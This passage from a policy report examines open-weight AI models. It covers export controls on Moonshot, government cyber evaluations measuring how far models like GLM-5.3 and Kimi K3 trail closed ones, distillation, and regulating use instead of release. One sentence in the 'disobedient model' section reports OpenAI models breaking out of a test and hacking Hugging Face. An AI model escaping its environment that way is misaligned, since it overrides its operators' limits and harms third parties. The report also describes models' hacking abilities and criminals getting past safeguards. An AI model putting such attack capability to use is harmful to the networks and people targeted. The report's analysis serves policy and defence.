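| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Suppliers of controlled American goods to Moonshot | An official called talks preliminary in July; no listing known |
| Treasury sanctions on Moonshot | Americans who do business with Moonshot | Threatened in July; none known |
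| Supply-chain rule | American hosts and companies that use Chinese APIs | Officials killed an earlier draft; no new rule known |

Schwartz describes the Entity List talks as preliminary in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. By the autumn the administration was acting on chips instead. The November rule on remote access added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American officials had already accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. On 24 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List on suspicion of diverting advanced chips to China. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and the other six as affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation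 since 2024.

None of these measures affects the copies of Kimi K3 already in the United States, and an American company can still download another.

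## How far behind are open-weight models, and what does the delay buy?

People who download an open-weight model get abilities that the best closed models had some months earlier. Nobody has to enforce this delay, and it applies to foreign states and criminals as much as to hospitals. Some supporters of open release consider the delay a safety margin, because defenders with access to closed models can prepare for what everyone will soon be able to download.

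### Measuring the lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes a common way to measure capability lag, the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones. If an open-weight model released on date D scores S on a test, and a closed model first scored at least S on date T, the lag is D − T. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on an index of hard general tests, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

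A lag measured in months does not show how much weaker the open model is. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If closed models suddenly improve, the last measured lag stays the same, and the new lag can't be measured until an open model matches that improvement.

The lag also grows between releases. If the best open model is four months behind at release, the lag will be seven months three months later, unless a better open model has come out by then.

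### The British study

In its July 2026 study, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It began with 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security training, such as a data analyst. Another 25 required one to three years' experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

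At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models then attacked a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, got about as far. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

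AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro was more than 7 months behind on the network attack, so the 7-month figure describes GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. When a model stalls, testers cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

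The open models were cheaper on the short tasks as well as on the network attack. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on the tasks that both always solved. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These figures use the developers' list prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. It probably underestimates the open models slightly, since the testers did not look for the setup that suited those models best. But the simulated networks are easier to hack than many real ones, with no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

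### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes released their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of its tests, ExploitBench, a model is told about each of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and has to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

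On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it a way in.

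UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months, and they ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which a customer cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The difference in what a criminal could get from the two kinds of model was therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

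GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and published the weights only after vetted security partners had evaluated it for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, lists its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's but below the 78% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside testers confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security company Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

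### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates range from about three to eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, cites outside data for a general lag of four to eight months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the general lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on hacking alone. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured how long a human would need for the hacking tasks a model can complete. The table's CAISI figures come from the release dates of the closed models that CAISI judged similar to GLM-5.2.

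| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | General index | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
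| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | Several | About 7 |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | Several | 5.7 |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of task. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, *GLM-5.3* lists a score of 84.5% for Z.ai's model, slightly above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no lag on that test. GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym, with six hours for each, while Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. CyberGym may be too easy to separate the best models, since all eight in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%.

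The estimated lag depends on the choice of index, even for general ability. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats a popular calculation with Epoch AI's index instead of the one yaroslavvb used, and the graph looks noticeably different. The sources also disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking or in general ability. CAISI's comparisons put GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag in hacking.

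The measured lag also depends on which closed models count as the frontier. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. Counting it from that date gives a longer lag than counting only models that any customer could use.

The time and tokens that testers give a model can matter more than any of this. Kimi K3 solved 36 ExploitGym tasks when it had two hours for each, and 70 when it had six. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of task it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5, measured by how long a human would take. The length of task that the best models can complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, so this gain of about 1.8 doublings was equivalent to ten months of progress. If open models respond in the same way, an attacker could make up the whole lag by letting one run for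 longer, which costs little at V4-Pro's prices. Extra tokens will not always be enough, though. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of the network attack even with 100 million.

All these figures describe the best open models, which need expensive hardware. For models that fit on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the lag was a year or less.

### Testing a forecast

In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. If the lag of 4 to 7 months applied to them too, an open model would match them between August and November. AISI did not make this forecast, and said its result was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the April jumps.

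GLM-5.3 came closest. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself. Abdullahi (2026) describes the result a little more cautiously, under the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Z.ai released the weights at the end of August, four to five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but a company does not usually gain by saying that a free rival is nearly as good as its own product.

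Barry's figure of six to seven months suggests a longer wait. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before either of the April models existed. Even if Barry counted from mid-October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, the date would be March or April. GLM-5.3 also trails the leaders in carrying an attack through several stages, having managed three attacks out of 13 in Irregular's test.

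The forecast was therefore about right for writing exploits and probably too early for hacking as a whole. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, within the forecast period, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of it.

### Distillation and chips

A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. This spares the developer some of the work of discovery, but it cannot start until it can use the stronger model. That would produce a persistent lag of some months.

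American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Fable, which Moonshot denies. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In a statement translated by CSET, China's commerce ministry cites the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against the charge. That argument has some force for Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July, because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for every customer for more than two weeks in June. But a short interval could also mean that copying is quick.

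The Decoder thinks distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests but so poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of programming but few of attacks. If this is right, closed developers can make open-weight models take longer to catch up on dangerous skills by refusing to answer questions about them, even while competitors copy their models' other skills.

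GLM-5.3 suggests that this protection would not last long. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the model's gains to post-training, the training that follows the main phase. Z.ai says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up this stage. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so few outsiders could have copied it, yet GLM-5.3 came near it at writing exploits. Z.ai could still have learned from other closed models, but it seems to have come this close without using Mythos Preview.

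The same result weakens the case that a shortage of chips will keep Chinese models well behind. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of the American company SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. But Z.ai more than doubled an important score in two months without training a new base model. In the long run, progress may be harder without a larger base model. American officials allege that Moonshot already had access to NVIDIA's restricted GB300 chips.

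Slower releases would lengthen the average lag. Moonshot estimates that the time between its major releases could double. If a single developer made all the best open models and released one every four months, the latest would be two months old on average. With eight months between releases, it would be four months old on average. Doubling the interval would therefore add about two months to the average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

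### What defenders can do with the time

The strongest example of preparation so far is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders before anyone else. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If open-weight models did not lag, attackers would have had a similar model at the same time.

But finding a flaw protects no one until users install the repair, and publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Developers of open-source software often publish a change to their code before the finished update reaches users. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 used such changes to the Firefox browser to build working attacks for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. Thousands of repairs from a project like Glasswing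 would create as many opportunities for attackers, unless developers shorten the time between publishing a change and delivering it to users.

Large software companies can make good use of a few months' delay, but other defenders cannot. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Each is right about some defenders, because a cloud company can protect all its customers with one change, while a hospital may depend on old machines that are hard to update.

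Defenders outside the big companies may get no time to prepare, because they have no early access to the closed models. They start preparing on the day attackers get the same open-weight model. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai cited this lack of access as a reason to publish GLM-5.3, saying that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced tools too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

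#### Attacks so far

Criminals quickly took an interest in open models. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. In August, researchers at the company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The rise began soon after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but this does not show that GLM-5.3 caused it. Resold access can also end the preparation period early, by letting attackers use a closed model before any open model has caught up.

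The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. This is good evidence that defenders can still win against current open models. It is less reassuring about future models, because installing every update does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Many organisations also neglect basic security. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

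#### When the danger begins at a fixed level

A steady lag protects people best when the danger depends on which side has the better model. If defenders search their software with a model six months ahead of the attackers', they can keep finding flaws first as long as the lag lasts.

Other dangers begin once a model reaches a certain level of capability, however much better the best closed model is by then. Kimi K3 can occasionally take over a small, weakly defended network, and copies of it will still be able to do so in five years. For dangers like this, the lag only delays the earliest date in the first-release formula by some months. That delay would make permissive release tolerable if defenders could use it to remove the weakness, which here would mean securing every small network.

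Biological weapons may be a harder case than hacking. In a study that AISI describes, people without a scientific background used leading models to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models. The lag may be shorter than in hacking, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's best closed model on questions about biological weapons. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population usually takes longer than the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for hacking.

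## Can governments regulate the use of models instead of their release?

A government that had no say in a model's release can still regulate what people do with it. A bank needs a licence to lend money in Italy wherever its software was made, and a fraudster in Leeds can go to prison whichever model they used to write the emails. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), the founder of the website software Drupal, criticises the debate over open weights for often treating release as the only decision that counts. If he is right, a lenient release rule abroad matters much less than the most-permissive-country argument suggests, because each country can still regulate use on its own territory.

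### Services offered to the public

In 2023 seven Chinese agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

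Companies and universities that use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. A start-up in Chengdu that offered the public a homework helper built on a downloaded model would have to go through the process, but a factory could use the same weights to search its own manuals without doing so. It makes no difference where the weights came from. A developer that only uploads a file of weights arguably offers no service.

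The measures are still called "interim" but appear to remain in force. A 2026 Just Security proposal to regulate Chinese models instead of banning them described China's content review as a current requirement.

Public services are fairly easy to regulate because they need customers. If ordinary people can find an app, so can officials.

#### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy used data protection law against DeepSeek within days of R1's release. On 28 January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied the next day that they had never planned to enter the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores and were not subject to EU data protection law. But the authority found that the website still worked in Italy and that existing users could still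 log in.

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists the breaches. The privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of people's data. DeepSeek kept the data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed a representative in the EU. Ignoring the order could lead to fines or criminal penalties.

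The order does not mention the weights, which stayed online. datenschutz-notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* describes the model and its code as freely available for anyone to use and modify. The authority objected to what DeepSeek did with people's data, and a local copy sends DeepSeek none. An Italian law firm could therefore run R1 on its own server without breaching the order or defeating its purpose. The firm would itself be responsible under data protection law for what it did with its clients' records.

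The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), and nobody appears to have reported its withdrawal since. DeepSeek did make some concessions in Europe, adding a section for European users to its privacy policy in February 2025 and appointing an EU representative in May, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to.

It cooperated much more readily in South Korea, where it admitted that it had not considered local law when it launched. It withdrew its app from the stores on 15 February 2025 at the regulator's recommendation. It then added age checks and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training, and stopped sending new prompts to another Chinese company. The service resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the value of the Korean market and partly to the Korean regulator's reputation,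 since it had once ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

Christakis and Raj conclude that European regulators have little power over a company that treats Western markets as optional. Worldwide, downloads of DeepSeek rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release. But the Italian authority's job is to protect people in Italy, which it can do without reducing DeepSeek's use in Belarus. Christakis and Raj credit regulation with keeping DeepSeek's share of Western markets low, although many people there were already using ChatGPT and may have had no reason to switch.

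The same authority can also act against American services. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 over its privacy notices and protection of children, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

### Duties on companies that use models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of models and also on "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems for anything other than private purposes. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Deployers of these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A bank that scores borrowers must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights before it starts using the system. Fines can reach €15 million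 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a bank in Milan downloads Kimi K3 and builds it into a system for judging loan applications. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones like this. The bank would count as the system's provider as well as its deployer, because it, not Moonshot, chose to use the model for lending. It would have to do the testing and documentation that a software supplier would normally do, even if a Chinese rule let Moonshot publish the weights.

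These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers negotiated a postponement during the year that would move the start date for uses such as lending to 2 December 2027. The bank therefore probably does not have to meet them yet. Other laws already overlap with some of these duties. Since January 2025, a separate regulation has required EU financial companies to manage the risks of their computer systems, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions about people. The AI Act's bans, for example on some systems that score people's social behaviour, have applied since February 2025.

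### Bans on official use

A government has the most control over the computers it owns. On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed an annual defence law whose section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek or High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Pentagon had 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the section also covers AI from other companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and binds contractors. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case. A separate section removes DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

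Unlike the Italian order, which depends on where people's data goes, this law depends on who made the model. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarises the definition as AI developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer or entities associated with High Flyer. The law therefore seems to cover even a copy of R1 on the Pentagon's own servers. Such a copy would not send secrets to China, but it could still write insecure code.

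The Energy Department's rules also cover local copies. Christakis and Raj recount that in August 2025 the University of Idaho, following the department's requirements, banned DeepSeek's products, including "downloadable 'open weights' AI models", from all department-owned devices.

Civilian agencies followed in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, although the government did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover their national security systems. Australia, Taiwan, Canada and several European countries have restricted DeepSeek on some or all government devices since early 2025.

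These bans do not bind private users. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that American businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on such models works through the government's own purchasing, and thinks a ban on downloading them might be unlawful. Official bans still influence some private companies. Optus and Telstra, two Australian telephone companies, banned DeepSeek on work devices after their government did.

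### Liability and criminal law

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said, but the tribunal held it responsible because the chatbot was part of its website. The tribunal did not need to know which model the airline used or who had released it.

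From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury or certain other losses must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the product. It is debatable whether Moonshot's free weights would be exempt, because Moonshot also sells access to the same model. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

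Criminal law also applies regardless of the tool. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used chatbots to help create a computer virus. The conviction required no special law on AI, because making a virus was already a crime in Japan.

### Four cases

The rules on use reach different people, and some of them apply only after the damage. The table follows four cases through them.

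| Case | Before the harm | After the harm | Effect of a lenient release rule abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank uses an unsafe model | Deployer duties, banking rules, data protection law | Fines and claims for compensation | Small |
| A local fraudster uses a downloaded model | Fear of prosecution; checks by banks | Prosecution; refunds to victims | Moderate, because fraud becomes cheaper |
| An attacker abroad uses a downloaded model | Only security rules for the possible victims | Prosecution, if anyone can arrest the attacker | Large |
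| A model acts against its operator's wishes | Duties to limit and monitor the system | Claims against the operator | Small if the operator is at home, large if abroad |

#### The bank

The strongest case for regulating use is a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications. Supervisors can find the bank and revoke its licence, and it has enough money to pay compensation. They can also inspect its system before it judges any applications. If a Chinese developer publishes an unsafe model, the bank can decide not to use it.

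#### The local fraudster

Suppose someone runs a small model on a laptop to imitate a grandson's voice and persuade a pensioner to transfer money. The AI Act requires disclosure of such imitations, but a fraudster will not comply. The threat of prosecution deters some people, but prosecution itself comes only after the fact, if the police identify the caller.

A government can do more to prevent fraud by putting duties on the bank that handles the transfer. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer fraud up to £85,000. The sending and receiving companies split the cost, so both have a reason to stop a suspicious payment, whichever model produced the voice. But the scheme covers only transfers within the United Kingdom.

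#### The attacker abroad

An attacker in another country can break the law in the victim's country while staying out of reach of its police. Russia's constitution, for example, forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. The victim's government can charge the attacker and hope for an arrest if the attacker travels abroad. Otherwise it can only regulate potential victims, by requiring hospitals and power companies to install updates and keep backups. Other countries' rules on releasing models matter most here, because they determine which models the attacker can run privately.

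#### The disobedient model

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using online services. An agent may do something its operator did not want, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their test and hacked Hugging Face. Buytaert points out that when a model writes a command to delete a database, the command runs only if the people who set up the agent gave it the ability to do so. A rule for deployers could require human approval for such commands, a record of every action and a way to undo mistakes.

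Once the damage is done, the victim could seek compensation from the operator, much as the passenger did from Air Canada. Criminal law fits this case badly, because hacking offences usually require that a person meant to get in without permission. Prosecutors might have to show instead that the operator was reckless, where the law allows that. If the operator is abroad, the victim faces the same difficulties as with the foreign attacker.

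### The case for regulating use

Buytaert argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choice that made the harm possible. A company that offers a closed model usually makes most of those choices itself, while open weights divide them among several parties. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to publish it. A hosting platform decides which files to check. A software company that builds the model into a product decides what the product can do without human approval, and the user decides whether to misuse it.

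Buytaert would regulate each of them separately, as governments do with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

Regulating use has practical advantages over controlling release. A rule about lending or database permissions also applies to closed models, stolen models, and foreign models the government did not anticipate. It lets most people keep the benefits of open weights, and it does not require other countries to agree.

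Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go beyond rules for users. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on keeping models from people or on making the models behave well. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences and say it "must become central". For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, and a hospital with good offline backups can recover from a ransomware attack without paying.

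#### When to block a release

Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only if there is clear evidence both that the release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but thought one eventually would be.

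Requiring a ban to reduce the danger is sensible, but governments should apply that test to the combined effect of their bans, because two bans together can delay a model that neither would delay alone.

Clear evidence may also come too late. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, writes that scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses, and wants layered defences in place before AI-enabled weapons are "demonstrably effective". Guerra is arguing for preparation in general, but the point is more pressing for published weights, because if the first convincing evidence is an attack with an open-weight model, a government can no longer block that model. Buytaert's approach, which would make developers responsible for testing, therefore depends on thorough tests before release. Only a government with power over the developer can require them.

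### When national rules on use are not enough

#### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability encourages people to take care because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. This stops working when the damage is much larger than what they own. Suppose a company with assets A has a chance p each year of causing harm H. The expected harm to society each year is p × H. The company can lose at most A, so its own expected loss is p times the smaller of H and A.

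Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that does $10 billion in harm. Society's expected loss is $10 million a year, but the company's is only $50,000. Liability alone gives the company no reason to spend more than that on precautions each year, even if $1 million would remove the risk entirely. Compulsory insurance would help by making more money available for compensation, and an insurer might insist on precautions. But no payment can compensate people who have died, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone who wants to start a pandemic.

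Criminal penalties also have little effect on an attacker who expects to die or escape. Against such attackers, a country has to rely on prevention or resilience.

#### Resilience takes time

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how quickly AI transforms society. Two of them make this case at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). This is reassuring about some dangers, but hospitals and power companies, which have to become resilient, also change slowly.

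Adopting AI can also create new weaknesses. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. Resilience is still worth investing in, but some protection will therefore arrive after the models it is meant to protect against, so a delay in release would be useful.

Supporters of resilience can also support prevention. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers detecting, responding to and recovering from biological attacks, and its chapter on prevention includes the risks of general-purpose AI models.

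#### Harm that crosses borders

One measure in that chapter is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Screening regulates use at a point of control, because a person with a model's instructions still needs physical material. It works whether the instructions came from an open or a closed model.

But DNA screening is a weakest-link good. If most countries require it and one does not, an attacker can order DNA from a company there, and a virus made with that DNA can spread to countries that screened every order. For a harm like this, regulating use instead of release does not remove the need for international agreement, because the most permissive country's rules can put every other country at risk in either case.

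Some forms of resilience depend much less on cooperation. Each country can improve its own hospital ventilation and store its own protective equipment. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, since one country can develop it and supply the rest. Western regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most of the world waited longer for doses.

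## Why do China, France, the UAE and the United States allow open-weight release?

Companies that publish model weights and the governments that let them often have different reasons. A start-up may release weights to attract customers, while its government may permit the release to gain allies. Either could change its mind without the other.

### China

China's newest open-weight models include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Hedlin also lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

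#### What the companies gain

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek R1 changed the managers' minds. They saw that a company could become famous by giving its model away, then earn money from its API and partnerships. Li also said that Chinese companies face a particular problem, because Americans would not trust a closed service run from China ("people just don't accept your API") but might run the weights on their own machines.

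A shortage of chips is another reason to publish. A developer has to divide its chips between training the next model and serving customers, and Webster notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to do both. Once the weights are public, hosting companies can use their own chips to serve customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. Tests show a gap of months between the models, so two years is a better estimate of the gap in hardware.

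A developer can release a model's weights and still earn money from it. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to negotiate with the company, and Sharma cites reports that revenue from Moonshot's own API has tripled since it released Kimi K3.

Alibaba needs outside hosts less because it runs a huge cloud business. Webster thinks this is the most likely reason Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API earlier in 2026. With Qwen3.8, it went back to publishing its top model and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Cheung and Wang describe a dispute inside the company in January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted more income from the API. As far as anyone knows, Beijing had no part in either decision. A Chinese company can therefore close its best model for commercial reasons, whatever the government prefers.

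#### What the government gains

At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to promote open source and called this a "rare, historic opportunity", according to The Wire China (2026). At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the development bank China set up a decade earlier, except that the new body offers models instead of loans.

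Many countries already use Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, and developers have put more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

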